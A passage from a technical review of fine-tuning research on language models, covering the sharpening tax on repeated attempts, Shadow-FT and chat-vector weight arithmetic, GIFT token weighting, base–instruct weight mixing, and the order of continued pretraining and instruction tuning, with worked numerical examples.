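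Centaur had a milder form of this problem. The choices in the slot-machine game came from a simple learning model instead of real players. Centaur predicted them better than the Llama model of the same size, but when it played on its own it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second game, which Centaur had seen in training, it predicted people's choices well but, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. In a card-sorting test that was new to it, it made many more errors than people. Namazova and colleagues call the Llama models "base" in the main text and "Instruct" in the supplement, so the comparison can't show which kind of starting model produces more realistic behaviour.

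One possible reason is that Centaur learned patterns in people's sequences of choices and made little use of the task details. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own similar models by replacing the details of what participants saw, and the feedback they got, with generic text. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training, so they had been using those details. But the test measured predictions, and a model that uses the details to predict a person's next choice can still play badly on its own.

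Oh and Gobet also started from base models, citing the results on Psych-201. Other developers of behavioural models have started from instruction-tuned models. Cao and colleagues did so for their survey predictor, which performed slightly better than the version that started from the base model.

### Repeated attempts and the sharpening tax

When a program can check the answers, the usual measure of a model's range is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a success:

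pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in four attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model gains from repeated attempts. The gain is the sum of pass@K − pass@k over every k smaller than K, the maximum number of attempts. With K = 2, this is pass@2 − pass@1. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's gain minus the post-trained model's.

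They prove a result for an extreme case, in which post-training changes the success rate to either 0 or 1 on a fraction λ of the tasks, selected regardless of how hard they were for the base model. The gain from repeated attempts then falls by the same fraction λ, because more attempts don't help on a task the model always solves or always fails.

Take ten tasks that a base model solves half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@2 is 75%, a gain of 25 points. Post-training now makes five tasks certain successes and one a certain failure, and leaves the other four alone, so λ = 0.6:

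| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 70% |
| pass@2 | 75% | 80% |
| Gain from a second attempt | 25 points | 10 points |
| pass@3 | 87.5% | 85% |

The gain has fallen by 15 points, which is 60% of 25. The post-trained model is still better with one or two attempts, but the base model overtakes it with three, because the post-trained model now fails one task on every attempt.

"Tax" is a slightly misleading name, because the tax would be the same 15 points if all six tasks had become certain successes, even though the model would have lost nothing. Oh and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the share of first attempts that fail. In the example, this gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the base model and 0.10/0.3 = 0.33 for the post-trained one, a tax of 0.17. With six certain successes, the post-trained figure would be 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 and the tax would be zero.

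They measured the tax on 14 pairs of models and three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. With up to 128 attempts, the adjusted tax was positive in 36 of the 42 cases. One of the largest effects was for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Share of tasks, in 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
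| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The post-trained model was more reliable, but the base model solved 88% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained model. The base model took the lead after about three attempts. Smaller base models generally needed more attempts to catch up, and the 4B version of Gemma 4 still hadn't caught up on WebShop after 128 attempts.

The comparison treated the two kinds of model differently. Base models got a simple prompt and a more forgiving program for reading their tool calls, which on one benchmark raised their average pass@32 from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard setup, because the base models' setup made them worse, and Oh and colleagues switched off their extended reasoning in the main comparison. A model may also be able to solve a task that it never solved in testing. A model with a 1% chance of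 success on each attempt fails 128 times in a row 28% of the time, and a little fine-tuning might make such a task much easier for it.

#### Learning from sampled attempts

The range of attempts matters for training as well as for use. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a correct answer even if the model would never have found it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a success before training can make it more likely. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of attempts at each task and compares each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. With a success rate of p and n attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

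1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures when p = 0.5, 57% when p = 0.1 and 8% when p = 0.01 or 0.99. A model that almost always succeeds or almost always fails on most tasks will therefore learn little from further training of this kind. After post-training, Gemma 4 31B produced both successes and failures on only 30% of the WebShop tasks, even in 128 attempts. But a base model that succeeds 1% of the time has the same problem, so the better starting model is the one with more tasks at intermediate success rates.

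Reinforcement learning on a single task can narrow the range further. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the puzzle game Sokoban with PPO, another common method. Averaged over five runs, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then adjusted the sampling temperature for each puzzle during training, making attempts more varied on puzzles the model usually failed and less varied on those it usually solved. This raised pass@1 to 61.1% and pass@128 to 69.7%, recovering much of the lost range but not all of it. They didn't train the base version of Qwen2.5 for comparison.

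### Would task fine-tuning restore the distribution?

Most of these measurements come from models as released, so they don't test whether task fine-tuning would restore the distribution. There is reason to expect it to help. Fine-tuning on human answers with the negative log-likelihood again penalises overconfidence, and in the SubPOP experiment it removed nearly all of the chat model's disadvantage on familiar surveys. Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes extra reward for correct attempts that agree with the model's other attempts at the same question, and for wrong attempts that disagree with them. This should make the model's answers more consistent when it is right and more varied when it is wrong.

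Any lasting damage would be easiest to find on unfamiliar tasks. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned base models of different sizes on Psych-101. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times larger than another had a loss 0.062 lower on the Psych-101 experiments. Fine-tuning reduced that difference to 0.014, but on experiments that were not in the training data, the difference only fell from 0.118 to 0.104. Fine-tuning could similarly hide a difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version on familiar experiments without removing it on others. To find out, researchers could repeat Centaur's training from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and compare the two models on the new experiments in Psych-201.

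## Why can updates learned on the base model work better?

A developer can fine-tune the base model and then add the resulting weight difference to the instruction-tuned model. In most published tests, this works better than fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model directly. The main reason seems to be that it does less damage to the skills the instruction-tuned model already has. The evidence that the base model is better at learning the task itself is much weaker.

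### Shadow-FT and the chat vector

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, proposed the method after finding that fine-tuning instruction-tuned models often gained little or made them worse. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who tested recall from lists.) Let W_B be the base weights, W_I the instruction-tuned weights, and Tune(W) the weights after task fine-tuning that starts from W. Shadow-FT produces

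W_I + (Tune(W_B) − W_B)

whereas direct fine-tuning produces Tune(W_I). The two cost the same to train and work with either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

Adding a change learned on one model to another is plausible only if the models are similar. Wu and colleagues measure the gap between them as

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|)

which is 0 for identical weights. For Llama 3.1 8B it averages 0.016, and it was below 0.05 for every pair they checked. Because the denominator counts both models' weights, a σ of 0.016 means that instruction tuning moved the weights by about 3% of their typical size. That was enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so a low σ doesn't show that two models behave alike.

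For example, a base model with two weights might have the values (2.00, −1.00) and its instruction-tuned version (2.04, −1.06), so σ = 0.10/6.10 = 0.016. Fine-tuning the base model on the task moves its weights to (2.10, −0.97), a change of (0.10, 0.03). Shadow-FT adds this change to the instruction-tuned weights and gets (2.14, −1.03).

The same result comes from starting with the fine-tuned base model, (2.10, −0.97), and adding what instruction tuning had changed, (0.04, −0.06). In general,

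W_I + (Tune(W_B) − W_B) = Tune(W_B) + (W_I − W_B)

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, had already used the right-hand side. They called W_I − W_B the chat vector and added it to versions of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained in another language. In one variant, they also fine-tuned the model on about 80,000 prompts and responses before adding the vector. GPT-4 rated that model's answers in Traditional Chinese at 7.37 out of 10, compared with 6.46 for a model that started from Llama 2 Chat and went through the same continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues use the same arithmetic, though they describe their method as different in task and motivation.

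### Results and exceptions

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000 highly rated examples from a general collection of instructions. They tested the models on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge. Each score below averages the three subjects and, for the fine-tuned models, also averages full fine-tuning and LoRA:

| Model | Untouched | Direct | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
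| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 43.5 | 39.3 | 44.1 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi 6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Shadow-FT beat direct fine-tuning on 11 of the 13 models tested. The exceptions were Falcon3 10B and Yi 6B, and Llama 3.1 8B was nearly a tie.

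Shadow-FT had a large lead over direct fine-tuning only on models that direct fine-tuning made worse. Direct fine-tuning lowered the scores of five models by more than a point, and on those Shadow-FT led by 2.3 to 7.9 points. On the other eight, Shadow-FT ranged from 0.4 points behind to 1.4 points ahead. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because an unlucky run of direct fine-tuning makes it look harmful and also widens Shadow-FT's lead. Shadow-FT improved on the original models by only 0.5 to 3.5 points.

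The pooled averages also combine training methods that had different results. For Qwen3 4B, direct full fine-tuning averaged 67.4, close to the untouched model's score, while direct LoRA averaged 64.0. LoRA's biggest loss was in code, and nearly half of that loss came from the code-execution part of one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 41.8 to 13.1. The score on HumanEval, which tests writing programs, fell only from 77.9 to 76.4. Such a large drop on one kind of question looks more like a problem with how the model answers than a general loss of programming ability.

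#### Learning something new

The ChartQA experiment is closer to what a developer with a single task would do. Wu and colleagues trained image-reading models with LoRA on 10,000 questions about charts:

| Model | Untouched | Direct | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.36 | 53.48 | 54.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.92 | 60.28 | 63.80 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 22.12 | 74.44 | 74.12 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 30.92 | 79.92 | 80.60 |

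The instruction-tuned models could clearly learn this task. Fine-tuning them directly gained between 16 and 52 points, and learning on the base model instead changed the result by −0.3 to +3.5 points. Any resistance that instruction tuning creates had little effect here.

#### Fine-tuning the base model alone

A developer who doesn't need a general assistant could skip the final addition and use the fine-tuned base model as it is. Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 1B and 1,000 examples of medical reasoning. They also tried the reverse of Shadow-FT, learning the change on the instruction-tuned model and adding it to the base model. These are average scores on five medical benchmarks:

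| | Added to the base model | Added to the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.54 | 32.20 |
| Change learned on the base model | 30.09 | 34.90 |
| Change learned on the instruction-tuned model | 29.24 | 31.35 |

The update learned on the base model improved both models, and the update learned on the instruction-tuned model made both worse. This is the paper's best evidence that training on the base model produced a better update, because damage to skills gained from instruction tuning wouldn't explain why the base model also got worse. However, the differences on the base model are under a point and come from one small model.

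The fine-tuned base model scored lower than the directly fine-tuned Instruct model (30.09 against 31.35), but one benchmark accounts for the difference. On the medical part of MMLU Pro, the base model scored about 13 both before and after training, roughly half the Instruct model's score. On the other four benchmarks, the fine-tuned base model averaged 34.5 and the fine-tuned Instruct model 33.2. Wu and colleagues don't report which prompt format they used for the base model, so the format could explain its low MMLU Pro score.

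### What the training traces show

Wu and colleagues believe that a model's tendency to follow instructions interferes with new learning. Their evidence is the loss and its gradient (how steeply the loss changes as the weights change), recorded while training Qwen3 8B with LoRA. At the start, the instruction-tuned model's loss was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times larger. Its gradient then fell sharply within the first 11 of 61 steps, while the base model's fell more gradually, by 58%. By the end, the gradients were about equal, and the instruction-tuned model's loss was 2.4% higher. They interpret the early fall as the model becoming rigid.

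The same figures could also mean that the instruction-tuned model learned quickly. It closed about nine-tenths of the gap in loss, and gradients naturally shrink once a model has made the easy improvements.

Overconfidence would produce this pattern at the start of training. In the earlier example, the answers split 60–40 between A and B. A language model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities. The average gradient of the loss with respect to A's score is the model's probability for A minus A's actual share. This gradient is 0 for a base model that gives A a probability of 0.6, but 0.3 for an instruction-tuned model that gives it 0.9. The instruction-tuned model also has the higher loss, even if it is just as good at identifying which answers are likely. A few training steps can reduce its confidence, which lowers both the loss and the gradient.

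The final 2.4% difference in loss is harder to dismiss, because the models saw each example only once and the loss at each step came from examples they had not yet trained on. So the instruction-tuned model did predict this kind of text slightly worse after equal training. But this is one run of one model, and a 2.4% higher loss is small compared with a drop of several points on benchmarks.

### Other explanations for the damage

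#### Worse solutions replacing better ones

The benchmarks in the main experiment mostly test skills that the instruction-tuned model already had, and it probably had little to learn from 2,000 general examples. Imitating them could replace a good way of solving problems with a weaker one. Qwen3 8B has a thinking mode, in which it can reason at length before answering. After direct fine-tuning, its pass@k in this mode was more than 30% below the untouched model's, however many attempts it had. After Shadow-FT, its pass@k stayed close to the untouched model's.

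A later retest supports this explanation. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 2,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Direct fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lowered its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.3 to 21.2. Shadow-FT also lowered it, to 38.0, but left the scores for general knowledge (68.7 to 68.6) and instruction following (71.2 to 71.9) almost unchanged. Both methods therefore did harm in the subject the data covered, which would be expected if the examples were worse than the model's own solutions. In that case, the developer's main problem would be the data.

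Shadow-FT does less harm than direct fine-tuning, but it doesn't reliably improve a strong model. Ruan and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them scored lower after Shadow-FT than before it. Qwen3 8B also scored lower, while Llama 3.1 8B improved from 16.8 to 18.0.

Ruan and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Training on text the model didn't write can spread those probabilities out, and a slightly higher chance of a bad token at each step adds up over a long solution. The damage might have been much smaller at a lower temperature.

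#### Updates that are too large

A badly chosen learning rate could also explain why direct fine-tuning does worse. Wu and colleagues searched four rates, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, for Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA ranks from 4 to 512. Shadow-FT beat direct fine-tuning at every rank, so the learning rate is less likely to be the whole explanation, at least for that model. Direct fine-tuning did worse as the rank rose, which suggests that giving training more freedom to change the weights increased the damage. Ruan and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for every method, so their comparison can't show how well direct fine-tuning would do at its own best rate.

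Scaling an update after training is an easy way to test whether it is too large. Wu and colleagues multiplied the change learned on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by different factors before adding it to the Instruct model. The average mathematics score was 56.2 with no change, 59.0 with half of it, 59.5 with all of it and 57.9 with double, so half the change gave 85% of the gain from the full change. They report no such experiment for the change learned directly on the Instruct model. If adding half of that change kept most of the learning and removed most of the damage, the problem with direct fine-tuning would simply be that its update is too large.

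#### A mismatch in format

Qwen3 8B's thinking mode might also explain the training traces. If the training format makes the model likely to start with a block of reasoning, but the example goes straight to the answer, the model will assign the answer's first tokens very low probability. The loss and gradient would then start high and fall within a few steps, as they did in the traces. The model would also learn to skip its reasoning, which could account for the damage to thinking mode. The base model would not start with this tendency to produce reasoning first.

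Researchers could check this by putting an empty reasoning block in every training example, or by plotting the loss separately for the first few tokens. Ruan and colleagues turned thinking off when testing Qwen3 8B because their training solutions contained no reasoning blocks. Shadow-FT still lowered the model's score, from 51.8 to 49.8, but they don't report a score for direct fine-tuning of that model.

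### Theories of resistance to fine-tuning

#### Distorted features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied image models with pretrained layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and a new final layer, which turns the features into an answer. It compared training all the layers with training only the final one. Training all the layers was more accurate on images like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from different sources (59% against 66%).

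A small example shows how this can happen. The right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained layer computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with both weights at 1, and the final layer multiplies the result by v. Setting v to 2 solves the task completely. Suppose, however, that v starts at 0 and that x₂ is 0 in all the training data:

1. Training only v raises it to 2, and the model is right on all inputs.
2. Training everything raises v and b₁ together, until their product is 2. With very small steps they end at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.
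3. The training data never involve x₂, so b₂ stays at 1.
4. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is perfect on the training data and wrong on anything that involves x₂.

The harm depends on how far the final layer starts from the right answer. If v had started at 2, nothing would have needed to change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the final layer first and then the whole model. In their experiments, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on unfamiliar images.

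For language models, this theory predicts that whichever model starts closer to the task will do better after fine-tuning. In the survey experiment by Suh and colleagues, the chat model started much further from the human answers, and after fine-tuning it trailed mainly on the unfamiliar survey, as the theory predicts. Cao and colleagues' Instruct model also started further away but finished slightly ahead, which the theory doesn't explain. On most tasks with a fixed answer format, the instruction-tuned model starts closer, so the theory predicts that it will do better. The analogy is loose because the proof is about simple linear models with a new, untrained final layer, while a language model's final layer has already been pretrained.

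#### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training undoes what a model learned from a small dataset much faster than what it learned from a large one. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. A stiff spring stretches less than a weak one under the same pull, and more data makes a stiffer spring. For each dataset,

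size of the dataset × change in the model's distance from it ≈ the same constant

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there is 100 times as much pretraining text as instruction data, and new training moves the model 0.001 further from the pretraining text, it will move the model 0.1 further from the instruction data.

In this theory, resistance to new training comes from pretraining, which both starting models share, and instruction tuning resists only weakly. This contradicts the claim Wu and colleagues cite the theory for, that instruction tuning makes a model resist new training. The theory predicts that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model directly will quickly undo its instruction tuning. The base model has no instruction tuning to undo, so an update learned on it should be safer to add to the instruction-tuned model afterwards. This fits the damage that Wu and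 colleagues found, though for a different reason from the one they give.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Ji and colleagues report that the pull back towards pretraining grows with model size, but in the Shadow-FT experiments, direct fine-tuning did less damage to larger models, lowering scores by 2.3 points for Qwen3 4B, 1.4 for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 14B model. The derivation also treats the model as if it were trained on all the datasets together, not one after another. And as post-training grows to hundreds of billions of tokens, the difference in size between the pretraining and post-training datasets, which drives the effect, gets smaller.

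#### Greater sensitivity after longer training

Springer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the longer a model has trained, the more sensitive it becomes to changes in its weights. An instruction-tuned model has trained for longer than its base model, so the same change should harm it more. The size of this difference depends on the amount of post-training, which may be small compared with a very long pretraining run.

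Shadow-FT poses a problem for this explanation, because it also changes the instruction-tuned model's weights. When Wu and colleagues added twice the change learned on the base model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it still did better in mathematics than the untouched model. If the model were fragile in every direction, it should have done worse. It could be fragile only in the directions that direct fine-tuning takes. One could test this by adding random changes of the same size to both models and measuring how much each one's loss rises.

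### A Gemma model that seemed to resist

A more recent result looks like strong resistance to fine-tuning. In *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models to write what a user was thinking, given an app or shopping screen and a description of the user. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the recorded one, with 1 as the closest match. Qwen3-VL 8B reached 0.783. Gemma 4 26B, trained on the same 13,796 examples, reached only 0.441, slightly below two leading commercial models with no training on the task. In 4% of the test cases, Gemma wrote planning notes but no answer. Bissa and colleagues suggest that its reasoning training was too strong for LoRA at rank 16 to displace.

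The training settings offer a simpler explanation. Bissa and colleagues describe them as identical, but their table lists a batch of 262,144 tokens per update for Gemma and 32,768 for Qwen, so Gemma had only about an eighth as many updates. Its learning rate was also set to rise gradually over the first 100 updates. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, three passes through the data would take about 79 updates, and training would have ended before the learning rate reached its full value. Gemma would have got past this warm-up only if the examples averaged more than roughly 630 tokens.

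Bissa and colleagues also don't report Gemma's score before training, so we can't tell how much training changed it. They didn't train a base version of either model. We could learn about instruction tuning from this experiment if they repeated it with equal numbers of updates and added Gemma's base model.

### GIFT: letting the instruction-tuned model weight the data

Ruan and colleagues' own method, GIFT, tries to make the change learned on the base model fit the instruction-tuned model better. It has three steps:

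1. The instruction-tuned model reads each training answer and assigns a probability qₜ to each token.
2. The base model trains on the same answers with LoRA, but each token's loss is multiplied by qₜ.
3. The developer adds the resulting change to the instruction-tuned model, as in Shadow-FT.

The loss is therefore

L = −Σₜ qₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and tokens that the instruction-tuned model finds unlikely count for little. In ordinary training such tokens dominate. They supplied 79.7% of the total loss in the mathematics data, and GIFT reduced their share to 29.6%. The extra step is cheap, taking about two minutes for 2,000 examples on one graphics card.

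| Model and subject | Untouched | Direct | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 51.8 | – | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Ruan and colleagues credit these gains to guidance from the instruction-tuned model, but most of the improvement over Shadow-FT on Qwen2.5 7B came without it. The score rose from 38.0 to 41.0 when the base model supplied the weights qₜ, and by another 1.9 points when the instruction-tuned model supplied them. Ruan and colleagues also didn't try the weighted loss directly on the instruction-tuned model. If most of the benefit comes from ignoring improbable tokens, direct fine-tuning with that loss might do nearly as well, and training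 on the base model would be unnecessary.

The weighting is also unsuitable for a task whose target is a distribution. Suppose the real shares of two answers are d₁ and d₂, and the instruction-tuned model gives them probabilities q₁ and q₂. The weighted loss is lowest when the trained model's probabilities are proportional to d₁q₁ and d₂q₂. If a group splits 60% to 40% and the instruction-tuned model predicts 90% and 10%, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, so the trained model learns to predict 93% and 7%. A survey predictor trained this way would be even more overconfident than the instruction-tuned model. The weighting may do no harm in mathematics, where GIFT on Llama 3.1 8B stayed ahead of both Shadow-FT and the untouched model at every number of attempts that Ruan and colleagues tried.

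### Adding only part of the difference

A developer with both models can also choose a point between them. Partial adaptation uses the weights

W_B + λ(W_I − W_B)

where λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the instruction-tuned model. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tried nine values of λ on 18 models. They measured performance on 21 language tasks with solved examples in the prompt. They also ran AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to open-ended requests over those of an earlier version of GPT-4. Here are some of the results:

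| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | – |

The full instruction-tuned model was never the best on the 21 tasks, and for 17 of the 18 models a mixture beat both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Part of the gain comes from selection, since İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine settings on the same tasks they report, so gains of one or two points could shrink on new tasks. Instruction following was often much worse at the best λ, but for large models this loss shrank quickly as the mixture moved closer to the Instruct model. With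 Llama 3 70B at λ = 0.625, the score on the 21 tasks was still 4.9% higher than the Instruct model's, and the win rate fell by at most 1% of its value.

Among the released models, the base version was ahead in nine pairs and the Instruct version in the other nine. The gains from mixing two models suggest that each had something the other lacked or used less well. But mixing can also help by making the model less wordy, since many of these tasks call for short, exact answers. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging weights did not reliably reduce forgetting, so the gains may depend on the kind of test.

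İrsoy and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the mixtures. A halfway model might be a good starting point because it could keep most of the instruction-tuned model's skills with less of its overconfidence, but this is a guess that a developer would have to test.

### When adding weight differences fails

Two changes to a model's weights combine well only if each has nearly the same effect with or without the other. For example, suppose a model computes the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Instruction tuning adds 0.1 to the first weight, and task fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the second. Each change alone raises the output from 1 to 1.1, and together they raise it to 1.21, close to the 1.2 expected from adding their effects. If both changes are 1 instead of 0.1, each alone raises the output to 2, but together they raise it to 4, not the 3 expected from adding their effects. The difference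 between the actual and expected output is a tenth of each separate effect when the changes are 0.1, and as large as each separate effect when they are 1.

Small differences are therefore safer to add, which is the best reason to look at σ. But σ measures only the distance between the two starting models. The size of the task update matters just as much, and training on 2,000 examples produces a much smaller update than several passes through a large dataset.

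#### Transfer across model versions

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how far apart two models can be for an update from one to work on the other. They added the difference between the Instruct and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Without any further training, the model's score for following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3, higher than the 80.5 of Llama 3.1's own Instruct version. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 19.3 to only 29.9, compared with 50.3 for the Instruct version.

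In the other direction, adding the difference between Llama 3.1's instruct and base weights to the Llama 3.0 base model raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7, well above the 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct. The results depended much more on which version supplied the difference than on which version received it. Most of Llama 3.1's advantage in mathematics evidently came from its post-training.

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are close relatives. To vary the distance, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. The first three come from training on general web text, and the last two from a later stage with more mathematics and science. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the differences to the other checkpoints. These are the results for the final checkpoint on GSM8K:

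| Difference added | Score | Score after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| From checkpoint 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |

The difference from the neighbouring checkpoint worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint. A difference from much earlier in pretraining ruined the model, even though it came from the same data and architecture. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works when the loss doesn't rise much along the straight line between the two models' weights.

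The last column shows that a low score can be misleading. Adding the difference from checkpoint 1 cut the final checkpoint's score to 19.6, but ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6. The mathematics examples alone can't account for that, because checkpoint 1 reached only 45.1 when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same data. Most of what the final checkpoint had learned since checkpoint 1 must have survived the addition. The models in the last four rows beat ordinary fine-tuning, but this may be because they benefited from two rounds of training on the same examples, one directly and one through the added difference.

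#### Vocabularies, missing base models and unwanted habits

One practical obstacle is that adding differences requires matching weights, and models with vocabularies of different sizes have different numbers of weights for their tokens. Huang and colleagues had to leave out the layers containing these weights when they added Mistral's chat vector to a Chinese model with a larger vocabulary. Another obstacle is that developers don't always release the base model, which makes Shadow-FT impossible. Wu and colleagues give Qwen3 32B as an example.

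Adding the difference also transfers all the habits learned in instruction tuning, including unwanted ones. Llama 2 Chat mostly answers in English. When Huang and colleagues added its chat vector to one Chinese model, only 20.9% of the replies to a set of safety questions were in Chinese. Fine-tuning the model on Chinese instructions and then adding half the vector raised this to 100%, with little loss in answer quality. Adding half the vector without fine-tuning also restored Chinese replies, but made the model much worse at following instructions.

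A survey predictor could have the same problem. Fine-tuning the base model on SubPOP teaches it to spread its probability across answers as people do, and adding W_I − W_B could bring back the chat model's overconfidence and its preference for one answer letter. Shadow-FT makes sense for a developer who wants an assistant with an extra skill. If the model only has to predict survey answers, the fine-tuned base model can already do that, and adding W_I − W_B might make its predictions worse while giving it abilities the task doesn't need.

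## In what order should the training stages run?

Continued pretraining (more next-token training on raw text, such as news or company documents) usually belongs before instruction tuning, because running it afterwards makes a model worse at following instructions. However, a model absorbs facts from documents better if it has first practised answering questions about similar documents. Task fine-tuning can also damage an instruction-tuned model's other skills, though a lower learning rate often prevents most of the damage.

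### What each order puts at risk

Task fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in instruction tuning, just as instruction tuning can overwrite what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Following instructions requires a = 1, the task requires a + b = 3, and the loss is the squared error.

- Instructions, then task: instruction tuning moves the weights to (1, 0). Task fine-tuning has to raise the sum by 2, and gradient descent splits the change equally, ending at (2, 1). The task is right and the instructions are wrong.
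- Task, then instructions: task fine-tuning ends at (1.5, 1.5). Instruction tuning moves a back to 1, so the sum falls to 2.5 and the task is slightly wrong.
- Both together: training ends at (1, 2), which satisfies both.

Real models rarely have such an exact solution, but training in sequence can evidently do harm even when the two goals are compatible.

With documents as a third kind of data, these are the main options:

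| Order | Main risk |
|---|---|
| base → documents → instructions → task | Task data weaken instruction following |
| base → instructions → documents → task | Documents, and then task data, weaken instruction following |
| base → documents → task → instructions | Instruction or safety training weakens the task skill |
| base → everything mixed | The kinds of data compete for the same weights |

A developer who wants to train a downloaded Instruct model on documents must use the order in the second row, because the company that released the model has already run the instruction stage.

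### Documents before or after instruction tuning

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of news articles that were too recent for the original pretraining. They then added the weight difference between the original Instruct and base models to the updated base model, instead of repeating instruction tuning.

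| Test | Original Instruct | Instruct → news | Base → news, plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 35.30 | 22.55 | 37.52 |
| MMLU | 63.83 | 65.52 | 67.51 |
| GSM8K | 75.06 | 68.01 | 73.16 |
| GSM8K, strict format | 74.98 | 55.42 | 49.51 |
| Average of all tests | 62.94 | 58.00 | 63.12 |

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. The Instruct model's IFEval score kept falling as it trained on more news text, to 29.21 after 100 million tokens and 26.80 after 500 million. Its score on MMLU, which measures knowledge, rose slightly. On GSM8K it lost 7 points under the more lenient scoring and 20 under the strict scoring. Much of the damage was therefore to the format of its answers. Adding the weight difference to the updated base model restored instruction following, but the resulting model scored lowest of all under GSM8K's strict scoring.

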